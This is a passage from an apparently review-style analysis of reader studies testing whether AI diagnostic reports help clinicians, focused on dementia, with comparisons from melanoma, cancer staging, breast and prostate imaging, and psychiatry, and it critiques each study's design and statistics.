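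The 26.25% is also a relative increase, averaged across diagnoses. For example, a rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.88 is an increase of about 26%. The largest increase was 73%, for prion disease, a rare and fast-progressing cause of dementia. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the neurologists' average for prion disease must have been below 0.58, which is close to chance.

Averaging can produce a large gain in such cases even if the neurologist contributes nothing. If a neurologist gives every patient a score of 0 for prion disease, all the patients are tied and the neurologist's AUROC is 0.5. Averaging those zeros with the model's probabilities halves each probability but keeps the patients in the model's order, so the "augmented" neurologist gets the same AUROC as the model.

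A neurologist who saw the model's output would probably move less than halfway towards it. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the AI's predictions closed only 18% of the gap between the radiologists and the AI. A neurologist who moved that far would raise the score for Lewy body disease from 30 to about 41. The result from Xue and colleagues is good evidence that the model's output contains information the neurologists lacked or underused, but it doesn't show how neurologists would use it.

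### A full report read second

AD-CARE's report is the only guideline-aligned one of the five. In the study by Hou and colleagues, five readers diagnosed the same 100 ADNI cases, first without the report and then with it. The table gives the results for all five readers.

| Reader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with report | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior neurologist | 69% | 79% | 3.4 times |
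| Senior neurologist | 77% | 83% | 5.1 times |
| Junior radiologist | 69% | 80% | 1.9 times |
| Intermediate radiologist | 71% | 81% | 1.2 times |
| Senior radiologist | 76% | 85% | 2.0 times |

Every reader's accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points, and the average went from 72.4% to 81.6%. Some of that improvement may have come from seeing each case a second time.

Copying could account for most of the rest, since a reader who accepted every AD-CARE diagnosis would score about 80%. The two senior readers scored 83% and 85%, so they may have corrected some of the system's mistakes. But the system itself could easily have scored 84% on a random sample of 100 cases, so chance could also explain their higher scores.

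The median time per case fell from 59.1 to 23.4 seconds. Familiarity with the cases would have contributed to this drop too. At four words a second, a person can read about 90 words in 23 seconds, and that leaves no time to look at the scan or the test scores. In many cases, the readers probably looked at the diagnosis and little else. If so, the time saved came partly from skipping the checks that a structured report is supposed to make possible.

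Some of the data may also have revealed the correct diagnosis. The readers and the system received cognitive test scores and "functional assessments", and ADNI's clinicians had based the reference diagnoses partly on such tests. Hou and colleagues don't say whether the functional assessments included the CDR. A reader who had it could have called a score of 0 normal, 0.5 MCI and anything higher AD. That rule would probably have been more accurate than the 69% to 77% the readers achieved alone, so they either didn't have the CDR or didn't use it this way.

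The readers had the same data in both sessions, so this overlap doesn't by itself create a difference between the sessions. But a system that reproduces ADNI's classification well could raise readers' scores without helping them recognize disease. Xue and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving the CDR out of their model, but one of the most influential inputs for predicting normal cognition was a rating of cognitive status based on the neuropsychological examination, which is already close to a diagnosis.

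The paper also credits three of its authors with completing the reader study. If they were among the five readers, they were testing a system they had helped develop, and they always knew when they were using it.

### A dashboard for predicting dementia

Liu and colleagues tested a different kind of report. Their system, Cerebra, estimates the chance that someone without a recorded cognitive impairment will get a dementia diagnosis within a few years. It makes separate estimates from health records, clinical notes and images (brain MRI or retinal scans), using whichever are available. A language model then combines these into a final figure, starting from the evidence behind the highest estimate and comparing it with the evidence behind the lower ones.

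Cerebra's final figure has to lie between the lowest and highest estimates from its sources, which can be a poor way to combine evidence. Suppose 5% of people get a diagnosis, and one person's estimated risk is 30% from the notes and 30% from the MRI scan. If the two sources were independent, the combined risk would be about 78%, because each raises the odds about eightfold. Cerebra's figure would still be 30%. The sources overlap to some extent, so the right figure would be below 78%, but probably above 30%.

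The clinician sees the result on a dashboard, with the main risk factors, supporting extracts from the patient's data and suggested next steps. They can also type questions about the evidence. The dashboard has many of the fields of a structured report but doesn't apply formal diagnostic criteria.

The risk factors may not match how the model used the evidence. For clinical notes, the software picks out the sentences that received the most weight, but the weights don't indicate whether a sentence raised or lowered the estimate. A separate language model assigns a direction based on the text, so it could label "sleeps poorly" as raising the risk even if that sentence had lowered the estimate.

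Liu and colleagues also compared Cerebra's reports with clinicians' notes and found that the reports matched the notes more closely than GPT-4o's explanations did. The comparison covered 482 patients whom Cerebra had rated as high risk, and used a note dated on or after each patient's first dementia diagnosis. Because the warning was correct for all of these patients, the comparison doesn't show how convincing the reports are when Cerebra raises a false alarm.

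The reader study had the best design of the five. Three neurologists and three primary care physicians each assessed 40 people, 20 with the dashboard and 20 without it. Liu and colleagues divided the cases into two matched sets and randomly assigned each clinician to one of two sequences. Some assessed set A without the dashboard and then set B with it, and the others assessed set A with it and then set B without it, so nobody saw the same case twice and neither condition always came first.

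| Predicting a dementia diagnosis within three years | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.8% | 83.3% |
| Sensitivity | 58.0% | 87.8% |
| Specificity | 73.5% | 78.7% |

The gain of 17.5 percentage points is 21 more correct answers out of 120. Most of it came from recognizing people who were later diagnosed. The paper gives a standard deviation of about 4 points for each accuracy figure, roughly what one would expect if the 120 assessments were independent. But the assessments came from only six clinicians and 40 cases, so the uncertainty about how other clinicians would do is larger.

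Copying is a less obvious explanation here than for AD-CARE. Cerebra's AUROC for three-year prediction was 0.80. If its scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the best cut-off would classify about 72% of an evenly split sample correctly. With the dashboard, the clinicians scored 83%, above both that estimate and the 66% they scored alone, so they may have combined their own judgement with the dashboard's evidence effectively. But if Cerebra did unusually well on these 40 cases, copying its score could still explain the result. A label-only arm would have helped to settle this.

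Half of the people in the study were in the high-risk group, but in the main hospital cohort only 5.55% got a diagnosis within the three-year window. The table below applies the study's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people from that cohort.

| | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Future diagnoses recognized, out of about 56 | 32 | 49 |
| People wrongly flagged | 250 | 201 |
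| Share of flagged people who get a diagnosis | 11% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 79% |

The dashboard would still improve accuracy, but by about 7 points instead of 17.5, and four out of five people flagged would not get a diagnosis in that time. These figures are rough, because clinicians who knew how rare the outcome was would probably flag fewer people in both conditions.

Liu and colleagues also report that clinicians recognized the type of dementia more often with the dashboard. For vascular dementia, the recognition rate rose from about 25% to nearly 75%. But the 20 high-risk cases were spread over several types, so each percentage is based on very few cases. Clinicians could also tick as many types as they liked, and someone who ticked every box would be counted as recognizing every type, so this measure needs to be reported with a count of wrong ticks.

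### The five studies side by side

| Study | Clinicians and cases | What the software added | Order of readings | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pemberton and colleagues (QReport) | 9 raters, 45 scans | Regional brain volumes, no diagnosis | Each scan twice, in random order | Accuracy 73.8% to 79.0%, not significant |
| Persson and colleagues | 2 radiologists, 366 patients | One hippocampal percentile | Each patient once per radiologist | AUROC 0.76 to 0.79, not significant |
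| Xue and colleagues | 12 neurologists, 100 cases | Nothing; researchers averaged the scores | One reading, without AI | AUROC up 26.25% in relative terms |
| Hou and colleagues | 5 readers, 100 cases | Full report with diagnosis and criteria | Each case twice, always without AI first | Accuracy up 6 to 11 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 40 cases | Risk score, risk factors, evidence and advice | Each case once, randomized crossover | Accuracy 65.8% to 83.3% |

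The gains were larger in the two studies where clinicians saw a diagnosis or risk score than in the two where they saw only measurements. This may be because clinicians benefit mainly from the software's conclusion. It could also be because a full report is more useful than a few brain volumes, since AD-CARE and Cerebra drew on much more than an MRI scan. The studies' tasks, clinicians and designs differ too much for us to distinguish between these explanations by comparing the results.

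Liu and colleagues used the strongest design, a crossover, but the most relevant report was the guideline-aligned one that Hou and colleagues tested in a different study.

### A study that could isolate the report's effect

A better study would extend Liu and colleagues' crossover design to three conditions. It might have 30 clinicians in three groups, and 90 cases.

| | Cases 1–30 | Cases 31–60 | Cases 61–90 |
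|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No AI | Label only | Label plus report |
| Group 2 | Label only | Label plus report | No AI |
| Group 3 | Label plus report | No AI | Label only |

Each clinician would see all 90 cases once, some under each of the three conditions, and every case would appear under all three conditions across the group of clinicians. The researchers would shuffle the cases separately for each clinician, so that practice and tiredness affected the conditions equally. The label would be the report's own conclusion and probability.

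The cases should be consecutive patients from memory clinics, including those with missing tests or more than one disease. The reference diagnosis should rest as far as possible on evidence that neither the clinicians nor the AI received, such as several years of follow-up, biomarker results held back from the case files, or a post-mortem examination. This would reduce the problem in the AD-CARE study, where the inputs included some of the evidence used to determine the correct answers. Post-mortem results are the most reliable, but using them alone would limit the study to people who had died and whose families had agreed to an examination.

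Reader studies should let clinicians name several causes, give a probability for each and choose the next test, instead of only choosing between normal, MCI and AD. For a patient like the 76-year-old woman, researchers could then see whether more clinicians suspected Lewy body disease, reviewed her medication or asked about her sleep after reading the structured report than after reading the single label "Alzheimer's disease dementia, 0.86".

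This design would give 900 assessments in each condition. If they were independent, they would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% with the label to 85% with the report. The QReport study supports a similar number of clinicians. Pemberton and colleagues estimated from the variation among their nine raters that 30 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain like the 5 points they observed, and 45 raters a 95% chance. But their estimate was for a report compared with no report. The gain over a label may well be smaller, and detecting a gain half that size would take about four times as many assessments.

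The study would be less informative about cases where the AI is wrong. A system with 80% accuracy would make 18 mistakes in 90 cases, so each clinician would see about six wrong labels without a report and six with one. Together, the 30 clinicians would make about 180 assessments of wrong labels in each condition, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. Researchers could include more of the system's mistakes, but clinicians might then notice that it was often wrong and become more cautious than they would be in practice.

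A fourth condition could give clinicians the findings and criteria without the diagnosis. The QReport results suggest that measurements can help even without a diagnosis, and clinicians who had to reach their own might read the findings more carefully. If they did as well as clinicians given the full report, developers could leave out the diagnosis so that clinicians wouldn't be tempted to copy it.

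The researchers should record how long clinicians spend on each part of the report but shouldn't hurry them. At five minutes a case, 90 cases would take each clinician seven and a half hours, spread over several sittings. At the median times Hou and colleagues report, the AD-CARE readers would have needed a little over two hours for all 200 of their readings.

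## Evidence from other specialties

None of the five dementia studies had a label-only arm, but a few studies in other specialties did, including two on melanoma. The explanations they tested are much shorter than AD-CARE's reports. These explanations name or mark findings on a single image and don't work through a set of diagnostic criteria, so the studies test only part of what a structured report offers.

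### A system that names the features of melanoma

Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can look very like an ordinary mole (nevus). Dermatologists examine suspicious spots with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and look for features such as grey patterns, white lines or black dots near the edge. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) describes a system that explains its diagnoses in terms of such features.

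The researchers drew up a list of features typical of melanomas and nevi, and 14 dermatologists applied it to 3,611 images. The dermatologists already knew each diagnosis, and they picked the features that explained it and outlined them on the image. A neural network then learned to predict the features from the images. Training also rewarded the network when its Grad-CAM map for a feature overlapped the dermatologists' outline.

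The network detects melanoma features, and the software diagnoses melanoma if there are at least two and a nevus otherwise. This makes the system a kind of concept bottleneck model with a very simple second step. A dermatologist who thinks that one of two listed features is absent can see that the diagnosis should change to nevus. The rule also classifies a lesion with only one detected feature as a nevus, however striking that feature is.

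The clinician sees the diagnosis, the names of the features, and an outline around the region that most influenced each feature's prediction. The text describes the evidence for a feature as strong if its calibrated probability is above 0.7. The dermatologists who advised on the design preferred outlines to coloured heat maps, which hid the lesion.

One entry on the list, "melanoma simulator", doesn't work as a finding. It means a nevus that looks like a melanoma, and it became the system's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus because one annotator had chosen it for most of the nevi. A clinician can't check it without first deciding whether the lesion is a melanoma, which is the question they are trying to answer. A dementia report that listed "Alzheimer's-type atrophy" as evidence for Alzheimer's disease would have the same fault.

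### Label against explanation in melanoma

In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians (nearly all dermatologists) assessed 15 images, first without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and explanation. At least two weeks passed between rounds. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues repeated the last two rounds in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), with 76 dermatologists, 16 images each and an improved system. A webcam or a dedicated device tracked the dermatologists' eyes during these rounds.

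The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% | Not tested |
| Label only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Label plus explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Added by the explanation | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |
| System alone | 81% | 86.5% |

In the 2024 study, nearly all of the improvement came from the label. The explanation added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Without testing the label alone, the study would have shown only a 7-point gain for the explained system. The 2.8-point gain in the 2025 study was statistically significant and amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

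The 2025 paper suggests several reasons for the difference. The earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image, which may have distracted them. The newer system was more accurate and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the older one could show several.

Chance alone may explain the difference, since a true gain of one to two points would be compatible with both results. In both studies, clinicians also always saw the explanation last, on images they had already seen. The 2025 paper cites research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, but that research was on radiology, and practice with the task could still have helped.

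The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the agreements added by the explanation were with correct predictions. In 2024, the explanation raised agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5%, or 2.4 more agreements per 100 images, but accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. When there are only two possible diagnoses, a clinician who switches to the AI's answer gains a correct diagnosis if the AI is right and loses one if it is wrong. The 2.4 extra agreements therefore included about 1.65 with correct predictions and 0.75 with wrong ones.

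That is almost exactly what would happen if the explanations persuaded clinicians regardless of whether the AI was right. The AI was right in about 70% of the cases where clinicians disagreed with the bare label, so changing a few of those disagreements to agreements at random would give nearly the same split. Agreement with wrong predictions rose from 63% to 67.9%, although this increase was not significant by itself.

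The 2025 figures look better, but they are too small to show that the dermatologists had become better at recognizing the AI's mistakes. Among the 25 who used the dedicated eye tracker, the explanation produced 13 more agreements with the AI in 400 assessments, about 11 of them when the AI was correct. The group's gain in accuracy was not significant.

The newer system's explanations were also less faithful. To train it on images without annotated features, the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis. The diagnosis therefore no longer has to follow from the features, and the system could name a feature that played no part in its conclusion. Even so, the newer system produced the larger gain in accuracy. This fits the case for reviewability, but the two systems differed in too many ways to settle the matter.

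### Confidence, trust and attention

The 2024 study reported that adding explanations to the label raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3% and their trust in the AI by 17.5%. These percentages make the changes look larger than they were. On the study's ten-point scales, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8, and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0.

The larger figures seem to be averages of each image's percentage change, which tend to exaggerate increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average to +25%, even though the average rating hasn't changed.

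Clinicians' trust also didn't depend on the system's reported certainty. With the explanation, their average trust rating was 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence and 6.96 when it did not.

In the 2024 study, clinicians who used dermoscopy most gained slightly more from the explanation, while those who rarely used it did best with the plain label alone. The 2025 study found no relationship with experience, but it measured experience by years in dermatology rather than by how often clinicians used a dermatoscope. A list of features may help only clinicians who already know how to recognize them.

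The eye tracking suggests that dermatologists looked at the explanations. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes settled on an average of 14.2 points with the label and 16.7 with the explanation. When they disagreed, the figures were 19.6 and 22.7. But the explained version also had more on the screen, and we can't tell from the number of points whether someone was checking a feature or trying to make sense of it.

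### Two more comparisons with a label

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, made a similar comparison for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina. Their network scores many small, overlapping patches of a photograph separately and then averages the scores. The highest-scoring patches therefore contribute most to the result, and no post-hoc method is needed to identify them.

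Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, graded 60 images in each of three conditions: without AI, with the network's predicted class and confidence, and with both of these plus up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. The researchers chose the images so that the network was right about 75% of them. They report that the system improved accuracy on mild disease by 17.5% and cut screening time by about a quarter. These figures describe the decision support as a whole, so they don't show how much the boxes helped beyond the label.

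Boxes suit this task because early retinopathy shows up as tiny bulges or bleeds in the blood vessels, which are easy to miss but fairly easy to confirm once pointed out. In a separate test, 96% of the regions the network highlighted contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked.

Explanations made less difference in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, where clinicians estimated how far a pregnancy had progressed. They saw the model's predictions in the second stage and explanations in the third. The explanations did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident in some estimates and less in others, perhaps because they were using the explanations to judge individual cases.

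### Cancer staging with explicit rules

Cancer staging is closer to guideline-aligned diagnosis because published rules turn findings into a conclusion. In the TNM system, T describes the size and extent of the main tumour, N the spread to nearby lymph nodes, and M the spread to distant parts of the body.

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten radiologists to stage lung cancers with help from a mock-up of an AI system. Its recommendations and explanations came from a consultant radiologist's real reports, and the researchers altered one recommendation for each participant to create a disagreement. This design kept faulty explanation software from distorting the comparison, but explanations from a real AI system may be worse.

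Each radiologist staged three patients, with a different kind of explanation for each:

- a heat map of the regions behind the recommendation
- a plot of the general concepts that the system had supposedly learned
- a decision tree showing how the system assigned stages.

The radiologists first staged the patient alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the recommendation, and again after seeing the explanation.

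Participants said they would be more willing to adopt a system with any of the three explanations than one that gave only a stage. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no difference, the median ratings were 5 for heat maps, 4.5 for concept plots and 4 for decision trees. Six radiologists ranked the heat map first, mainly because it was easy to use. Some preferred the decision tree because it followed their own reasoning, but it took more effort to read.

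The study also found that all three explanations were significantly useful, but the test compared the ratings with 1, the lowest possible score. Since no rating could fall below 1, the result shows only that most participants found the explanations at least somewhat useful.

The explanations hardly affected the radiologists' decisions. There were about 30 opportunities to change a stage after seeing an explanation, and only one radiologist did so, after seeing a concept plot, the kind of explanation most participants ranked last. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a similar result from a study in emergency medicine, in which physicians kept their diagnoses despite seeing AI predictions.

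The radiologists may often have been right to keep the original stage, since the researchers had deliberately altered some of the recommendations. Baskerville and colleagues report changes of stage but not accuracy, so their results can't show whether more changes would have been better. They suggest that the radiologists may have had too little time with the system to build trust in it, or that the recommended stage alone gave them the information they needed.

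The second reason seems particularly plausible. If a radiologist has found cancer only in the lymph nodes where the airways enter the lung (N1) and the AI recommends N2, the AI has probably counted a node in the centre of the chest. The radiologist knows where to look without an explanation. A neurologist who sees "Alzheimer's disease dementia, 0.86" has no such clue, so an explanation can add more in diagnosing dementia than in staging cancer.

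In the interviews, some explanations correctly showed that the mock system used poor logic, such as judging spread by distance from the main tumour, but participants often blamed the explanation instead of the system. A developer who kept only the explanations clinicians liked best might therefore remove the ones that expose errors.

The participants averaged nearly 15 years in practice, but all ten were also authors of the paper, so they may have been more interested in explainable AI than most radiologists.

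### Scoring systems for breast and prostate scans

Radiologists also use published scoring systems for some cancers. The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) gives standard terms for a lump's features, including its shape, margin and orientation, and a grade for how likely it is to be cancer. The Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS) scores prostate scans from 1 to 5. The reader studies below compare reading scans with AI based on these systems to reading them without AI, not to reading them with AI that gives only a label.

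In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system called IBUS with eight radiologists and 300 cases. The radiologists described each lump themselves in BI-RADS terms. IBUS combined their descriptions with the image and returned its three most likely grades, a probability of cancer and a heat map.

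| Average of eight radiologists | Without IBUS | With IBUS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| Specificity | 83.0% | 83.6% |
| AUROC | 0.755 | 0.788 |

Based on the published percentages, about 156 of the 300 lumps were cancers, so the average radiologist recognized nine or ten more cancers with IBUS than without it. The radiologists always did the aided reading second, after a washout of more than two weeks. IBUS alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% on these cases, higher than the radiologists achieved with it, so they could have detected more cancers by following its probability more often.

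The radiologists changed 237 of their 2,400 grades. For cancers, they raised 151 grades and lowered 15. For harmless lumps, they raised 47 and lowered 24. IBUS therefore made them more suspicious in general, which helped with cancers but moved more grades for harmless lumps in the wrong direction than in the right one. The figure of 151 comes from the paper's breakdown by experience, which lists 91 raised cancer grades by junior radiologists and 60 by senior ones. The paper also gives this figure as 175, but the changes would then add up to 261 instead of 237.

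When clinicians supply the findings, they know exactly what the system was told, but a mistake in their description can affect its advice. In one example, removing the word "indistinct" from the description of a cancer's margin lowered the predicted probability by 0.744. Two radiologists who described the same lump differently could get very different answers.

IBUS grades a lump by finding similar past cases and counting how often each grade occurs among them, rather than by applying BI-RADS rules. Its first choice matched the reference grade only 28.5% of the time on average, although most errors were between neighbouring grades. Zhong and colleagues do make good use of having two outputs. If IBUS gives a lump a low grade but a high probability of cancer, the contradiction can alert a radiologist to look again, which a system that returns only a label can't do.

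Evidence on prostate scans is mixed. Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, tested a commercial AI system with six readers and 100 patients, 26 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The readers scored each scan alone, then immediately scored it again with the AI. Their AUROC was 0.86 without the AI and 0.87 with it, and their agreement with each other did not improve.

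The readers changed only 35 of 600 scores, and residents made 19 of those changes. Ponsiglione and colleagues describe 23 of the changes in detail. Readers lowered the score in 15 of these cases, but five of those patients had significant cancer. They raised it in the other eight, but only one of those patients had significant cancer. So 12 of the 23 changes were in the wrong direction.

A much larger study, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, found that AI assistance raised the AUROC of 61 readers from 0.882 to 0.916. Sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, and less expert readers gained more. The smaller study could easily have missed a gain of that size. The two studies also tested different AI systems, and a shared scoring scheme doesn't guarantee that two products will help equally.

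Some of these tools save time, but faster reading may leave little time for checking. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a commercial product cut the median reading time from six seconds to three. AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.953, but accuracy didn't change significantly. Three seconds is enough to glance at an image and a score, but not to compare a list of findings with the scan.

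### Psychiatric reports that can withhold a diagnosis

Psychiatry has no equivalent of a biopsy, and much of the evidence comes from what patients say. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes PsyCIDRA, a system with two language-model agents. One agent, PsyCIRA, interviews the patient by text. The other, PsyDARA, reads the transcript and writes a report for an expert to review.

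PsyDARA's report first assesses whether the interview contains enough information. It then marks each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or unassessed. For each possible disorder, it lists the supporting, opposing and missing evidence. It names diagnoses only at the end, listing up to three from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, in order of likelihood and with high, moderate or low confidence. It can also name none.

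Marking evidence as "denied" or "unassessed" would remove the ambiguity of "no hallucinations recorded" in a report on the 76-year-old woman.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared the two agents with simpler versions that used the same language model for the same tasks but lacked the added tools and reasoning guidance. On 81 simulated patients held back from development, PsyCIDRA ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60.5% of cases and the simpler version did so in 51.9%, a difference of seven patients.

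In an earlier test on 53 simulated patients, researchers replaced the interviewer and the report writer separately, so the results show where such gains might come from. The table gives the number of patients for whom the correct diagnosis ranked first.

| Interviewer and report writer | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Both simple | 39 | 33 |
| Simple interviewer, PsyDARA | 40 | 38 |
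| PsyCIRA, simple report writer | 44 | 34 |
| PsyCIRA and PsyDARA | 44 | 41 |

Better interviewing accounted for the whole gain with Terra, but the report writer mattered more than the interviewing with Luna. Mohammadi and colleagues had used these patients while developing the system, so the figures are probably optimistic. Still, the results suggest that when a strong model writes the report, obtaining the right findings can matter more than organizing them well.

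The researchers also interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists read the transcripts without knowing which interviewer had produced them or what the reports had concluded. They judged that 43 transcripts supported a diagnosis and 58 did not. When both report writers analyzed all 101 transcripts, PsyDARA put the psychologists' main diagnosis first in 29 of the 43 cases, and the simpler version did so in 26.

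The difference was larger on the 58 transcripts that the psychologists thought didn't support a diagnosis. PsyDARA named a disorder in 19 of them, and the simpler version did so in 31. This is a useful improvement, but PsyDARA still gave an unsupported diagnosis, in the psychologists' view, in a third of these cases.

When an AI withholds a diagnosis, clinicians may think nothing is wrong, as some may have done when the AI deferred to them in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. A report that listed the missing evidence might prevent this, because the clinician would know what to find out. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test how clinicians respond to PsyDARA's reports, and they state that the reports don't establish faithfulness or clinical benefit.

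Another weakness of their reference standard is that the psychologists judged the same transcripts that PsyDARA analyzed. If the interviewer left out an important question, both could reach the same wrong answer. This is a real concern because the psychologists rated PsyCIRA's diagnostic questioning of the volunteers slightly lower than the simpler interviewer's (3.53 compared with 3.68 out of 5).

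### Which results carry over to dementia

How well these results apply to dementia depends on whether clinicians can check the findings quickly, whether they share a set of criteria, and how researchers establish the correct diagnosis.

| | Can a clinician check the findings? | Shared criteria | Reference diagnosis in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Yes, on the image | No single guideline | Biopsy |
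| Lung cancer staging | Yes, on the scan | Explicit TNM rules | A consultant's report |
| Breast lumps | Yes, on the image | BI-RADS, though readers apply it differently | Pathology |
| Psychiatry | Only by asking the patient | ICD-11 | Experts reading the same transcript |
| Dementia | Some on the scan, others only by asking | Competing versions | Mostly clinicians' diagnoses |

The melanoma and retinopathy results apply best to the parts of a dementia report that describe a scan. A neurologist can look at a marked stroke or a measured hippocampus just as a dermatologist can look at a marked grey pattern. A scan can't confirm that a patient hallucinates children in the garden, so these studies offer little guidance on how neurologists would use findings from a patient's history.

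Clinicians can disagree even about visible findings. In the 2024 melanoma study, pairs of clinicians who examined the same lesion had an average Dice score of only 0.28 for the features they chose. For comparison, two clinicians who each named two features and had one in common would score 0.5. A hippocampal volume compared with those of healthy people of the same age is more objective, so clinicians might agree more easily on measured findings in dementia than on the features of a mole.

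Stable criteria make a report easier to build and to judge. Chanda and colleagues warn that their approach needs an established vocabulary, and that choosing one of several can alienate clinicians who use another. Dementia specialists face a similar problem with the Alzheimer's Association and IWG criteria. A neurologist who rejects a report's definition of Alzheimer's disease may ignore useful findings. Researchers running a reader study could mistake this for a failure of the report if they didn't record which criteria the participants normally use.

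Psychiatry is the closest match for the history-taking part of a dementia assessment, where the main risk is failing to ask the right question. PsyDARA's way of marking missing evidence would transfer easily to a memory clinic. However, the study doesn't show that the reports would help clinicians there, because no clinician in the study used one to make a diagnosis.

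## Whether reports raise trust, and whether trust tracks accuracy

Psychiatry also offers some evidence on what makes clinicians trust an AI's conclusions, and familiar criteria seem to be part of it.

### What clinicians say they want

For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 people, including 20 clinicians, about software that infers a patient's mental state from data such as voice, movement and phone use. One clinician was happy for such software to use the criteria in the DSM, the standard American manual of mental disorders. But if the software had created its own cut-off, the clinician would ask, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?"

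Eight of the 20 clinicians said their trust would depend on whether the output agreed with sources they already trusted, such as established criteria or respected colleagues. Seven mentioned evidence of accuracy, and six mentioned agreement with their own beliefs and experience. Only one brought up seeing which variables contributed to the output. The interviews concerned possible future use of these tools, so they show only what clinicians expect to trust.

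In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), five psychologists at a Danish online clinic tried out a working model on invented patients. The model recommends treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. Its display shows the probability of each, how uncertain that probability is, and the evidence for and against, mostly as scores on questionnaires the clinic already uses. The psychologists liked this because it resembled their own reasoning. It also helped with one patient whose questionnaire totals were all low, by drawing their attention to an answer about having a phobia that several of them had overlooked.

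However, their trust grew largely because the model's output matched their own judgment. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and admitted that both of them might be wrong. Nobody had shown the psychologists how often the model was right. They trusted it to send clear cases to an interview, but not to make a diagnosis or turn patients away. All five were bothered that the model couldn't read what patients had written in their own words.

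The HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* likewise judged an AI system against their own clinical judgement. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, found much the same in a synthesis of 44 interview and observation studies. Explanations mattered most to clinicians when the AI disagreed with them, and some people thought proper validation mattered more than any explanation. One AI researcher called clinicians "black boxes too" because they can hardly explain their own diagnoses, and some clinicians agreed.

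This is a good argument for judging both doctors and software by their results. But agreement with the doctor's own opinion is a poor measure of software's results, because it favours software that adds nothing to what the doctor already thinks.

### A familiar score against AI advice

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared trust with behaviour in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. They asked 121 telehealth clinicians to diagnose eight people from their symptoms and a photograph of the throat. For the first four, the clinicians had the Modified Centor Score, a well-known rule that estimates the chance of strep throat from age, fever, cough, tonsils and lymph nodes.

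For the other four patients, the clinicians saw a mock-up of an AI system that answered "positive" or "negative". The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three kinds of supporting information: figures on the AI's accuracy, a chart of how much each visible sign had contributed to the answer, or similar and contrasting past cases. Two patients in each set of four had strep throat. The AI was always right, but the clinicians didn't know this.

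| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with chart of signs | AI with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Strep cases recognized | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Healthy patients sent for a strep test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

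The clinicians agreed with all three versions of the AI far more often than with the Centor score. Yet in questionnaires, they reported trusting the versions with accuracy figures and the chart of signs significantly less than the score. A researcher with only those answers would have expected them to agree with the score more often.

The gap in agreement is less impressive than it looks. The Centor score gave a chance of 11% to 17% for the patients who had strep throat and 5% to 10% for those who didn't. Gomez and colleagues counted a diagnosis of strep throat as agreeing with the higher figures. A clinician who took these percentages at face value would diagnose nobody with strep throat, and the researchers would score that as 50% agreement. Since the clinicians recognized only 10% of strep cases with the score, many of them probably did this, and they may have been following the score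 closely even though they appeared to ignore it.

The trust ratings also differed by only about 0.3 points, and the Centor cases always came first and involved different patients. The three versions of the AI ranked in the same order on trust as on agreement, although the differences in trust were small enough to be due to chance.

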